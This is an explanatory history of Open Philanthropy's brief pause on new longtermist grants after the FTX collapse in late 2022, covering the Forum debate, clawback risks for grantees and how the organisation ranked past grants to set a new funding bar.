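# Open Philanthropy's pause on new longtermist funding, November 2022 to January 2023

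## Longtermist funding in 2022 and the announcement of the pause

On 10 November 2022 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that advises mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paused most new grants in three fields: risks from advanced artificial intelligence, biosecurity, and the growth of the effective altruism community. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out how money and working time can do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people who will live centuries or more from now, and Open Philanthropy then labelled all three fields "longtermist". Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, announced the pause in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was collapsing that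 week, and its founders had been funding much of the same kind of work.

The pause was short. It stopped applying around the end of December, and Karnofsky declared it over on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). But the standard that a new grant had to meet stayed higher than before. So a researcher who ran out of money that winter may have done so for any of three reasons: FTX money that never arrived, an application that sat unread during the pause, or a refusal under the new standard. These overlapped in time and could strike the same person, which makes them easy to confuse. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

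### Who paid for longtermist work

Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in 2017. Formally, it recommends grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna decide what to do with their money. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023), Alexander Berger, the other co-chief executive, put the longtermist share of all its funding through 2022 at roughly 30%. The rest went to what it called global health and wellbeing, which includes malaria, farm animals and scientific research. Its longtermist grants in 2022 supported Redwood Research, which works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend); a Columbia University project on using ultraviolet light to reduce airborne disease; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

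Open Philanthropy also funded individuals directly. Its *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2022) records about $4.83 million over two years, awarded in February 2022, for people early in their careers. The programme mainly paid for graduate study, but it also covered one-off steps towards a new career. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists a further $6.76 million for 2022 to 2024. The organisation occasionally paid individuals to do research, and its grants database includes $110,000 to Jérémy Scheurer for independent work on AI alignment. Much of this funding came through open calls for applications. Berger credited the longtermist calls of 2022 with turning up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

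The second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched on 28 February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation and failed less than nine months later. Its money came primarily from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. According to *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), its team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The team told a reader that professionals could apply on their own behalf.

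*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the middle of June. By 1 September the fund put its awards at $160 million, a figure that Fortune (2022) repeated after the collapse. These totals include money that had been awarded but had not reached recipients by November.

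Many of the grants in the fund's June figures went to individuals and tiny projects. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000. Together they came to about $2 million, under 2% of the money, though a single grant might cover a recipient's rent for a year. Of those 119 grants, 110 came through "regrantors". These were more than a hundred people to whom the fund had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. The fund's staff screened each proposal for risks and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours.

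Beckstead and colleagues counted more than 30 grants for developing talent or changing career, from $1,450 to $175,000. The largest went to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor had read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach needed to answer an offer from a law firm, and he turned it down after the fund approved the grant within 24 hours. The grant worked because the fund decided quickly, but that speed also meant a person could give up a conventional job relying on a promise from a fund in its first year.

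The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller than these two. It is a donor-supported fund within EA Funds that makes many small grants to individuals, including AI safety researchers. Despite its name, it was not affiliated with the Future Fund. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months from January 2022, counts 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out, an average of about $37,000 per grant. Applications roughly doubled, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022.

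For applicants, this fund was only partly an alternative to Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of its income in 2022. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, was also an Open Philanthropy employee. The fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy had begun the year before. At the end of 2021 it received $2.583 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.417 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another institutional funder. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) expected that small donors would no longer be enough to support the fund's grantmaking.

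The grants in that 2022 report give an idea of how independent researchers, who work on personal grants without an employer, supported themselves. One anonymous researcher with a strong record in alignment got $90,000 for six months. Another got $14,125 for three months to build a tool for looking inside neural networks. Benedikt Hoeltgen got $19,020 for ten months of AI safety research with a group at Oxford.

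On terms like these, grantees have to reapply once or twice a year, and a month's delay in the decision amounts to a sixth of the income from a six-month grant. An organisation that loses a grant may have reserves or other donors, and its staff have notice periods. An independent researcher usually has savings at most. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, thought that self-employed grantees should get 20 to 40% more than an equivalent salary because they pay for the health insurance, payroll taxes and administration that an employer often covers.

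### Open Philanthropy's assets before the collapse

Open Philanthropy began 2022 planning to roughly double its giving within the year and triple it by 2025. It fell short of doubling, but recommended over $650 million in grants, up from roughly $400 million in 2021. That year its available assets lost almost half their value. Open Philanthropy explained in its review of 2023 that much of the drop, though "by no means all", came from the price of Meta stock, which Moskovitz held as a co-founder of the company. Together, the two changes roughly tripled its annual giving as a share of its assets.

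Open Philanthropy's tighter budget affected its global health work first. Partway through 2022, the organisation cut the sum it had tentatively set aside for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million, and it roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of global health and wellbeing grants. So by November, lack of money had already led it to raise its standard for grants in the half of its work unrelated to FTX.

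For years, a shortage of good projects had limited longtermist grantmaking, while money was plentiful. Berger wrote that only in the previous few years had the fields matured enough to absorb more. Spending grew in 2022 as a result. But once the fields could use more money and the organisation's assets had nearly halved, every longtermist grant competed directly with other uses of its money. In the autumn of 2022, its leaders decided to reconsider how to divide the money between the two sides.

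### The week of the collapse

The sequence matters for reading Karnofsky's post, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the week would end.

- On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that a significant part of the assets of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that Bankman-Fried had also founded, consisted of FTT, a token created by FTX. FTT was hard to turn into cash, and the report raised fears about the reserves of both companies, according to 6abc's *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*.
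- On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said that Binance would sell its FTT.
- On 8 November Zhao announced a plan to buy FTX. Around the same time FTX stopped some customer withdrawals, as press coverage reprinted in a Bahamian regulator's court filing, Rolle (2022), in *Affidavit of Christina R. Rolle*, describes.
- On 9 November Binance dropped the purchase after looking at FTX's books, which had an $8 billion hole in them, according to Blockworks' *FTX Bankrupt, Hacked, Investigated*.
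- On 10 November, at 22:23 by the EA Forum's clock, Karnofsky posted.
- On 11 November, at 02:04, the Future Fund's staff announced that they had resigned. Later that day FTX filed for bankruptcy together with more than 130 related companies.

The FTX Future Fund's team resigned less than four hours after the pause. The five signatories, who included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed them. *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) also said that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants to which it had already committed.

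None of this was public when Karnofsky wrote, so much of his post is conditional. He discussed what would follow "if" the FTX Foundation stopped or greatly reduced its funding. The foundation had done so by the next morning.

### The post of 10 November

Karnofsky wrote the post as questions and answers and warned that it would be incomplete. At the top, he reassured readers that Open Philanthropy remained committed to its longtermist areas, still expected to spend billions of dollars on them over the coming decades, and expected longtermist projects to keep growing in impact and output. In the same paragraph, he said that Open Philanthropy would raise its funding bar and did not know how many existing projects this would affect.

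His answer to the first question, whether the funds that Open Philanthropy directed had any exposure to FTX or related entities, was "No." Open Philanthropy later stated that it had also never received donations from FTX or the Future Fund. The pause therefore did not result from a direct loss on FTX.

The problem was the demand for grants, which affects the funding bar. This is the lowest value for money at which a funder will still make a grant. In a hypothetical case, a funder has $40 million and six applicants, each asking for $10 million. It ranks them by the good it expects per dollar and funds the best four, so the fourth sets the bar. If the budget falls to $20 million, the third and fourth applicants get nothing, although their projects are as good as before. They also get nothing if the budget stays at $40 million but another funder fails and two of its applicants outrank them.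 Future applicants matter too, because a dollar saved now may pay for a better project in three years. A funder that expects its field to grow should therefore be more selective today.

Karnofsky gave three reasons for a higher bar, and each corresponds to one of these mechanisms.

The first was FTX. If the FTX Foundation withdrew, Open Philanthropy would have to consider "a substantially larger set of funding opportunities" and could fund only a smaller share of them. It would not make some grants that it would once have made, and it would support some projects less generously.

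The second was that a falling stock market had reduced available capital over the past year, partly through a drop in Meta's share price. Karnofsky noted that newspaper estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune left out money already in foundations, and that Meta made up less of the couple's portfolio than some people seemed to assume. As of November 2022, he thought these estimates substantially understated the capital available.

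The third was that the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were both growing, and he expected that to continue.

Karnofsky did not say how much of the increase each reason accounted for. But the second and third had nothing to do with FTX, and he presented them as enough to require a higher bar on their own. If Binance had rescued the exchange, Open Philanthropy would probably still have raised its bar for longtermist grants in 2023, though perhaps by less. It is harder to argue that it would also have paused funding, because Karnofsky tied the pause to the suddenness of the news. His staff were dealing with "major new information" and could not yet tell whether it meant reducing support for a lot of projects or for relatively few.

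Open Philanthropy also had no numerical bar to adjust. Karnofsky acknowledged, "We don't have a crisp formalization of 'the bar'". Grantmakers had general guidance on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. This fell short of the ideal Karnofsky described in January, in which a funder would, in theory, estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant and make each one that beat the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. For longtermist work, "value" would mean something like a reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. Because they had only rough guidance, staff had to rethink the bar before they could tell an ordinary applicant yes or no, which they eventually did by ranking past grants.

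Open Philanthropy therefore paused "most new longtermist funding commitments". Karnofsky listed the affected areas as Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness, and Effective Altruism Community Growth. The pause would last until the organisation had more clarity, which he hoped would be "within a month or so", but he set no end date. He also said that Open Philanthropy would ask many potential grantees to wait about a month but was likely to fund them within the next three months.

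In January he would call it a "soft pause", and the exceptions in the November text bear him out:

- Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments.
- It would provide money where core grantees needed it to avoid costly disruption to their work. Karnofsky did not define "core".
- It would go on making some new longtermist grants, mostly where a request was time-sensitive and also seemed highly likely to end up above the bar. This was especially likely for relatively small grants.
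- Its calls for applications would stay open by default, but in most cases staff would hold off on evaluating what came in.

Independent researchers' requests are small and often urgent, but the third exception also required a grant to look very likely to clear a bar whose height nobody knew. This favoured people whose work the grantmakers already rated highly over someone three months into learning a new field. The fourth exception disadvantaged newcomers more plainly. Open Philanthropy had been finding individuals and small projects through open calls. During the pause, a newcomer could still apply but would, in most cases, hear nothing until the pause ended.

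The pause did not cover global health and wellbeing, where Karnofsky expected no immediate changes. He initially said he had no special insight into the fraud allegations, but on 13 November he added a note saying he now thought it very likely that FTX had engaged in "outrageous, unacceptable fraud".

Open Philanthropy said it would consider FTX Foundation grantees whose work fell in one of its focus areas, and would evaluate them alongside its other opportunities. The post did not promise them separate funding or preferential treatment, though Open Philanthropy later opened a call for applications from Future Fund grantees affected by FTX's collapse. Until then, they faced the same pause as everyone else, with the same allowance for urgent requests.

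## The EA Forum's reaction and the effect on individual grantees

Many of the early replies to Karnofsky's post simply thanked him. He had written quickly in the middle of a crisis, and readers liked his plain "No" to the question of whether raising huge sums for good causes could justify fraud. Ozzie Gooen, however, was disturbed to find no apology, and asked whether Open Philanthropy had been responsible for the movement's ties to FTX. Karnofsky answered in March 2023 that nobody had held official responsibility for them. For people who lived on grants, the more important argument was over how much Open Philanthropy should now spend on projects that had lost their FTX funding.

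### Whether to rescue the Future Fund's projects

On the morning of 11 November, a commenter named Jakob wrote that Open Philanthropy should probably increase its longtermist spending "quite significantly" for about a year. He recalled that it had long said a shortage of good, ready projects limited its longtermist giving. He wrote that there were now plenty of projects that were already under way and had been vetted by people Open Philanthropy trusted. Funding them until they found another funder seemed to him an unusually cheap way to do good, and it might take less staff time than assessing new projects.

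Jakob also wanted Open Philanthropy to consider acting as an "insurer of last resort". A sudden loss of funding puts founders under stress and can damage their careers, and he expected some of them to leave the movement or choose safer projects afterwards. He also thought future founders would be more willing to try something ambitious if they saw the community share the cost of a downturn.

James Ozden replied about four hours later. He thought the Future Fund had probably used a lower bar because it had so much money, so its approval did not show that a project deserved Open Philanthropy's. Technology stocks had fallen and he expected a year or two of recession or slow growth, so he thought bridge funding could leave Open Philanthropy supporting below-bar projects for one to three years or longer. He suggested exit grants instead, which would give people about three months' money to move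 on to something else. He found the point about future founders harder to answer, but he thought effective altruists "of all people" should accept that some charities ought to close.

Jakob's case depends on the quality of the Future Fund's vetting. Ozden may be right about the small grants, because most came through regrantors and got only a quick check from the fund's staff, so the vetting was largely one regrantor's judgement. But he inferred the lower bar from the amount of money available, without comparing actual grants. His proposal also assumes that three months is long enough to find other work, which may be true for a programmer but is less likely for someone halfway through retraining.

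Michael Dickens agreed with Karnofsky, Jakob and Ozden, whose views are compatible if the budget is fixed. In that case, the best of the stranded projects displace the weakest that Open Philanthropy was about to fund, and the other stranded projects still get nothing. Jakob could therefore be right that there were more good projects to choose from, and Ozden could be right that Open Philanthropy should not fund them all. Dickens's position does not settle whether the budget should grow for a year.

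David Denkenberger questioned the case for a higher bar, which he wrote assumed that the 2022 rate of spending had been right while FTX still existed. He argued that if the movement kept recruiting or producing billionaires, it could justify spending at the 2022 rate, or even faster, despite the loss. He was writing in a week when one of the two largest funders had just failed, and his argument depends on a forecast about donors who had not yet appeared.

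Jakob agreed with the logic and generalized it. If a funder can predict that its bar will fall, he wrote, it should probably lower the bar already. If the weakest grant it makes this year does 10 units of good per $10,000, and it expects next year's weakest to do only 6, then moving $10,000 from next year's budget to this year's gains about 4 units. The funder should keep moving money until the two figures are equal. Jakob wondered when a funding bar should behave like a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. He accepted that a large, unexpected loss still pushes the bar up somewhat. By then he and Ozden differed mainly over how much it should rise and how to choose grants. Jakob suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting from that list.

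Will Aldred asked whether Open Philanthropy should move money from global health to longtermist work, since FTX's failure had changed the balance between them. After 50 votes, his comment had a net agreement score of minus one. Jack Lewars thought Open Philanthropy already held both areas to a common standard and would move money only if the new longtermist applications turned out better. Nuño Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing funds between different moral outlooks could handle a shock like this.

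Almost all of this discussion was about projects that the Future Fund had already backed. It rarely covered people who had no connection to FTX and were applying for a first grant that month.

### The call of 16 November

Six days after announcing the pause, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working in its three longtermist areas. They could apply if they had not received all the money promised to them, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received for FTX's creditors and depositors. Open Philanthropy also allowed for less direct losses, such as when a grantee had planned to pass money on to someone else who was expecting it. Staff confirmed in the comments that grantees with plenty of money in the bank could also apply.

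The form was short. According to one applicant, it had boxes for describing the grant in under 20 and under 150 words, and Open Philanthropy told people to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new.

Open Philanthropy judged applicants by the standard it used for its other longtermist programmes, with some allowance for "the benefits of stability and continuity". This gave Jakob a little of what he wanted, but fell far short of insurance. Open Philanthropy warned that it was raising its bar and might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. It gave priority to people who were short of time and whose work seemed highly likely to clear the new bar. When staff were unsure, they would try to answer by the applicant's own deadline, or within six weeks for cases that were not urgent, but they might take longer while they worked out where the bar should be.

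A grantee with a borderline project and no pressing deadline could use the special call and still wait almost as long as the pause lasted, since six weeks from 16 November was 28 December, about when the pause stopped applying.

One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would cover clawbacks, which are legal demands in a bankruptcy for the return of money paid out before the collapse. The reader thought a guarantee might cost little and spare grantees a lot of worry. A staff member replied that "for various reasons" Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer one. Another commenter suggested one possible reason, that a guarantee could make small grantees worth pursuing. Similarly, you probably would not sue a penniless philosophy student who negligently broke your leg, but you might if you learned that the student was insured.

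Open Philanthropy also invited donors who could give six figures or more either to contribute to the effort or to receive particular kinds of applications with the applicants' permission. A grantee might therefore reach a second funder through the same form.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support the career-transition plans of individuals affected by the Future Fund's collapse, a figure it updated in March 2024. It did not say how many people shared the money. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average of about $37,000 per grant, it would have covered roughly twenty people. This support resembled Ozden's exit grants, but the $753,162 was only part of what the call paid out, since Open Philanthropy recorded many of the other grants, including those to organisations, on separate pages. Five months after the call, a reader asked on the Forum how many grants it had produced and got no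 reply there. Without the total number of grants and the number of applicants, outsiders cannot work out the rejection rate.

### Promised money that never came

Markus, a software developer with more than fifteen years' experience, founded the Altruistic Agency in January 2022 to give effective altruist organisations technical help. A grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds, paid for a six-month trial. He worked with around 45 organisations and individuals, and estimated that he saved them at least 900 hours. A Future Fund regrantor then encouraged him to apply for money to hire a developer and a director of operations. On 9 November, he learned that the Future Fund had stopped paying. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (2022), which he wrote within days, describes the consequences.

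He thought he had that money for 2023. He had decided to move from Amsterdam to Brussels, where the salary and employment contract from his new foundation would also have met Belgian residency requirements. All of this fell through within a week, and he went back to fundraising "just to solve my own income situation, if nothing else". FTX's default caused the loss, not Open Philanthropy's pause, though the pause cannot have made it any easier to replace the money.

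Markus had chosen a legal form for his foundation that required a royal decree, and the paperwork was still going through when FTX failed. He thought he had probably "dodged a bullet", since without that delay he might have received the money and risked a clawback.

Another grantee had left her job and moved to a different country, believing that FTX's money would keep coming. She then had to pay to move home and start again. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, tells this story second-hand in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, and thought the grantee's decision would have been unwise even without the fraud. Researchers at top universities were also missing promised funds, and others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report.

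The fastest help came from Nonlinear, a much smaller group that was itself a Future Fund grantee but used money from other sources. On 13 November, it offered other Future Fund grantees bridge grants of less than $10,000, with a form that took under ten minutes (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). By 4 December it had received about 40 applications and approved around 10 of the most urgent, according to an intern who worked on the fund. About eight applicants had needed an answer in less than a week, and one in less than three days. A six-week target would have been too slow for them unless Open Philanthropy treated their cases as urgent. After Nonlinear closed applications, it directed people to Open Philanthropy and other funders.

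Grantees who gave up on replacing the money could look for a job. *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022) invited them to join a directory that High Impact Professionals would share with organisations looking for staff. When someone asked in April 2023 how many had found work this way, the organisers replied that they did not know, because they had not received feedback from employers and a survey would be costly.

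### Money that might have to go back

Grantees who had been luckier with their timing had a different worry. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posted as Molly, explained the law in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), with the warning that she could not advise individual grantees. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company recover some of its past payments for the benefit of its creditors. There were two main routes:

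- A "preference claim" covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about 11 August 2022. Molly wrote that people paid in that period would probably receive a request to return all or part of the money.
- A "fraudulent conveyance claim" can go back two years. It rests on an allegation that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach, and it is harder to prove. The recipient need not have done anything wrong or known that anything was.

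People who had a binding agreement but had not received the money could instead file a claim as unsecured creditors, though Molly was unsure that anything would be left for them. Markus had not signed a contract, so he probably could not do even that.

Another commenter had talked to lawyers who seemed to think preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. The two views could both be right, because a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, so FTX's lawyers might well ask for money they had little chance of winning in court. A grantee who got such a letter would still have to decide whether to pay a lawyer.

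Returning the money was not straightforward either. FTX announced a process for voluntary repayments in December 2022. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022) advised grantees to see a bankruptcy lawyer before repaying and to get a formal release of claims in exchange, because without a release they might face a second demand for the same money.

Large organisations were better placed to be cautious with FTX money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC called setting the money aside a "particularly straightforward" decision because it had spent little of it and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. Independent researchers living on their grants usually had neither advantage.

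Elizabeth had received two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 for a project to find or train research analysts, and had spent about 80% of the money by November. She could stop work at once because, as a freelancer, she kept substantial savings and was used to gaps between clients. Her grants fell outside the 90-day period but inside the two-year one. She waited for a demand for repayment, but received only one suspicious email, which she took for a scam. Later she tried for months to return the unspent money and got no answer, so she planned to give it to a food charity instead.

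For most small grantees, the uncertainty lasted two years. In April 2023, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that none of the fund's beneficiaries had yet received a formal demand letter. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly wrote that by 2024 many people and groups with grants under $50,000 had received one. The court-appointed examiner had found that FTX's lawyers did not consider the smallest donations worth the cost of pursuing, but Molly did not know what cutoff they used. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that the deadline for suing passed in November 2024. One grantee replied that New Zealand's six-year limit might still apply to them, and another had by then given the whole grant to charity. All of this resulted from FTX's bankruptcy and would have happened without Open Philanthropy's pause.

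### Slow payments and unread applications

EA Funds grants were also delayed from November. In September, the EA Infrastructure Fund had approved a grant for High Impact Engineers, a group for engineers in the movement. In mid-November, the group learned that Effective Ventures, the charity that handled the fund's money, had paused its grantmaking and payments. The group later signed a grant agreement, but heard in early December that the finance team had not yet sent the money.

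Rumours spread that the fund had stopped making grants. The head of EA Funds replied that it was still evaluating applications and paying grantees, but more slowly than usual, especially for large grants. Anyone who needed a decision within two weeks could email him with "URGENT" in the subject line. EA Funds also ran the Long-Term Future Fund, so the slowdown may have affected independent AI safety researchers too.

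The hold-up at High Impact Engineers came from Effective Ventures, not from Open Philanthropy's pause. The most likely explanation is FTX. Effective Ventures had taken FTX money, and some donors on the Forum were already wondering whether a clawback could reach their donations to EA Funds. Their concern had some basis. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that Effective Ventures had settled with the bankruptcy estate for about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

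Other cases cannot be traced to a particular funder. One person applied in October for a job with a city effective altruism group and heard in early December that the group had paused hiring because of funding. The group might have lost FTX money, or been waiting for Open Philanthropy or another donor.

The people harmed by the pause itself are the hardest to find. There seems to be no public count of the applications that Open Philanthropy left unread, and no first-hand account from an applicant who was kept waiting. This is only weak evidence that few people suffered, because applicants have good reason not to complain in public about the largest funder in the field, and a wait of some weeks is less striking than a lost salary.

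A later version of Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* gives six weeks as the usual target for reviewing a proposal. If the same target held in 2022, a person who applied on 11 November could normally have expected an answer by about 23 December. If staff opened the application only at the end of December and then took six weeks, the answer would have come in the second week of February. The pause would then have delayed the answer by about seven weeks, unless the applicant could show that the request was urgent and very likely to succeed.

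The effect of the seven-week pause on applicants depended on what they had to live on. Those who still had a job could keep it and wait, but those who had already resigned, or whose last research grant ended in December, had to use savings or take other work. Jeff Kaufman, who left Google for biosecurity in 2022, later guessed that the most common obstacles for people considering such a move were fear of loss and a lack of slack. Kaufman (2023), in *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, also wrote that staying funded had become harder since the summer of 2022. He worked at a non-profit throughout the pause, and he was describing the whole funding environment almost a year after the pause began.

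## How the new funding bar was set and the pause ended

Open Philanthropy took about seven weeks to decide how far to raise its funding bar, somewhat longer than Karnofsky had hoped. Its grantmakers had enough internal guidance to work with by the end of December, but it did not publicly announce the end of the pause until 30 January 2023, nearly twelve weeks after the pause began. Anyone who held back an application in January because they thought the pause was still on did so unnecessarily. Berger later wrote in the organisation's review of 2023 that it lifted the pause "early in 2023", which fits the announcement better than the change in practice.

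Some AI safety applications may have waited through January even without the pause, probably because Ajeya Cotra was busy helping FTX grantees. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) wrote that she started making grants for technical AI safety in October 2022 and was soon working full time on grantees stranded by the Future Fund. The three people who had run that programme before her had left for other roles in 2021. She wrote that she didn't have "a more normal program area" until about late January.

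### Ranking the old grants

Open Philanthropy had no numerical bar to raise, so its staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants using intuition and rough estimates of impact. Karnofsky then merged the rankings, mostly deferring to the team leads. Staff sometimes split a large grant and ranked the parts separately, because the first $1 million given to a project may do much more good than the next.

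The basic question for the rankers was which of two grants they would make if they could make only one. This question can favor a larger grant even when it does less good per dollar. For example, if a $5 million grant does 10 units of good per $10,000 and a $50,000 grant does 11, the large grant does 5,000 units in total and the small one does 55, so anyone limited to one grant would choose the large one. But a funder with a budget to spend should rank the small one first, because it does more good per dollar. Karnofsky initially defended the question, but after discussing it with Bastian Stern, he decided that ranking by impact per dollar was better. He suspected that most rankers had done this anyway because their instructions were vague. If some did not, small grants to individuals probably ranked lower than they should have.

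Once the list was finished, staff could see which grants they would and would not have made under any total budget.

### How much to spend each year

To choose that budget, Open Philanthropy estimated how much yearly spending would use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If a fund of size C earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and pays out the same sum S at the end of each year, it runs out after n years when

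S = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

If a $1 billion fund earns 5% a year, the rate in Karnofsky's own example, its owner can spend about $80 million a year (8% of the starting sum) for 20 years, or about $55 million a year (5.5%) for 50 years, before the money runs out. At $50 million a year the fund never runs out, since it earns that much. Making the money last 50 years instead of 20 lowers yearly spending by less than a third, which is why Karnofsky did not think the choice between them mattered much.

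Karnofsky also made a more important assumption, that longtermist work would receive 30 to 50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy. If the $1 billion has to cover everything the organisation does, the 20-year rate gives longtermist work $24 million to $40 million a year. He called this planning conservative and noted that the share might eventually exceed 50%.

He also left a wide margin, writing that spending under the new bar could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. For $1 billion of longtermist capital, that means starting at about $40 million a year. The fund would earn $50 million that year, so it would grow at first. His rough picture was that good opportunities would increase faster than capital for a few years and then at the same rate.

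### Tier 4 and better

Staff then divided the ranked list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and compared the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, tier 3 and so on. They broadly agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier-5 grants could be funded if they did not take a huge amount of time to investigate, but grantmakers had to bear in mind that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier. For a new application, a grantmaker would ask whether it was at least as good value as the weaker tier-4 grants, which Karnofsky assumed the grantmaker knew well enough to compare. He called the exercise "very messy" and "pragmatic".

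He could not describe the bar to outsiders in much detail because it consisted of comparisons with particular grants. He said that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months, measured in dollars, would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% tier 5 or better. His point estimate for the share that would have qualified under the new guidance was 55%, halfway between the two. He added that this did not make the other 45% bad grants.

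Haydn Belfield tried to reconstruct the list from the public grants database. He counted 142 longtermist grants since the beginning of July 2021, worth about $235 million. They ranged from $2,400 to $38.9 million, with the largest going to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank.

On Belfield's figures, 55% of the money is $129 million, which is also the total of the ten largest grants. Karnofsky's estimate would therefore hold if only those ten grants, 7% of all the grants, cleared the bar. It would hold almost as well if the three smallest of those ten and all 132 other grants cleared it, which would be 95% of the grants. Both cases are unlikely, but the percentages alone don't rule them out. Belfield's list was also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy had a backlog of grants it had not yet published.

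An independent researcher who read that 55% of past funding would have qualified learned very little about the chances of a $40,000 application. Within two hours of the post, Rubi Hudson asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, or at least a note on whether the bar had affected both equally, but nobody answered. Belfield asked whether a new project would now have to be better than the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months, and Karnofsky didn't answer that either. Belfield's reading is roughly right for the average dollar, but the average grant was much smaller than the grants that took most of the money.

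Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to be "flat or up" in the coming years despite the higher bar. A hypothetical example shows how spending can rise along with the bar. In the first year, a funder receives ten requests for $1 million each, scored from 10 down to 1. It funds the best six, so it spends $6 million and its bar is 5. The next year, it receives ten requests with the same scores, plus six more $1 million requests from applicants whose previous funder has failed, scoring 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2. It raises its bar to 7 and funds four of the first group and three of the second, spending $7 million. It rejects two requests in the first group, scoring 6 and 5, that it would have funded a year earlier.

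Funding for technical AI safety stayed roughly flat at first. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for it in 2022, and said in October 2023 that she had recommended a similar amount so far that year. She thought the figure could readily double with more staff, so a shortage of people to assess grants was also limiting spending in her field. An applicant could not tell from the flat total whether the funding bar or the staff shortage was the constraint.

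Rockwell Schwartz asked whether existing grantees should expect a wave of discontinued funding. Karnofsky expected more discontinuations than usual, but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan for them.

### Why a budget and not an estimate of value

Karnofsky still thought it would be ideal to estimate value per dollar, if staff could get informative numbers without spending too much time on them. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced a recommendation he believed or understood well enough to prefer to his informal judgement. He wanted staff to spend their time finding and assessing grants instead.

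He had faced the same problem years earlier. In 2015 Open Philanthropy set itself a yearly budget of 5% of available capital and required a grant to do more good than giving the same money to the world's poorest people. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, named in part for Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Karnofsky (2016) kept the budget but began to compare grants with the "last dollar", the final and least valuable grant that the existing capital would ever fund. To estimate its value, he imagined four developments, such as a change of view about animals or about the far future. Each had an independent 10% chance of revealing a use for billions of dollars that was five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saved money would therefore do on average 1.7 times as much good (0.34 × 5) as a gift to those charities, even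 if it did no good in every other case.

This was a reason to save, but it gave grantmakers little help in judging a particular request, because too much of a grant's value depended on the questions Karnofsky was most uncertain about. Ranking projects avoids some of this difficulty. Two grantmakers who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still agree on which of two AI safety projects is better.

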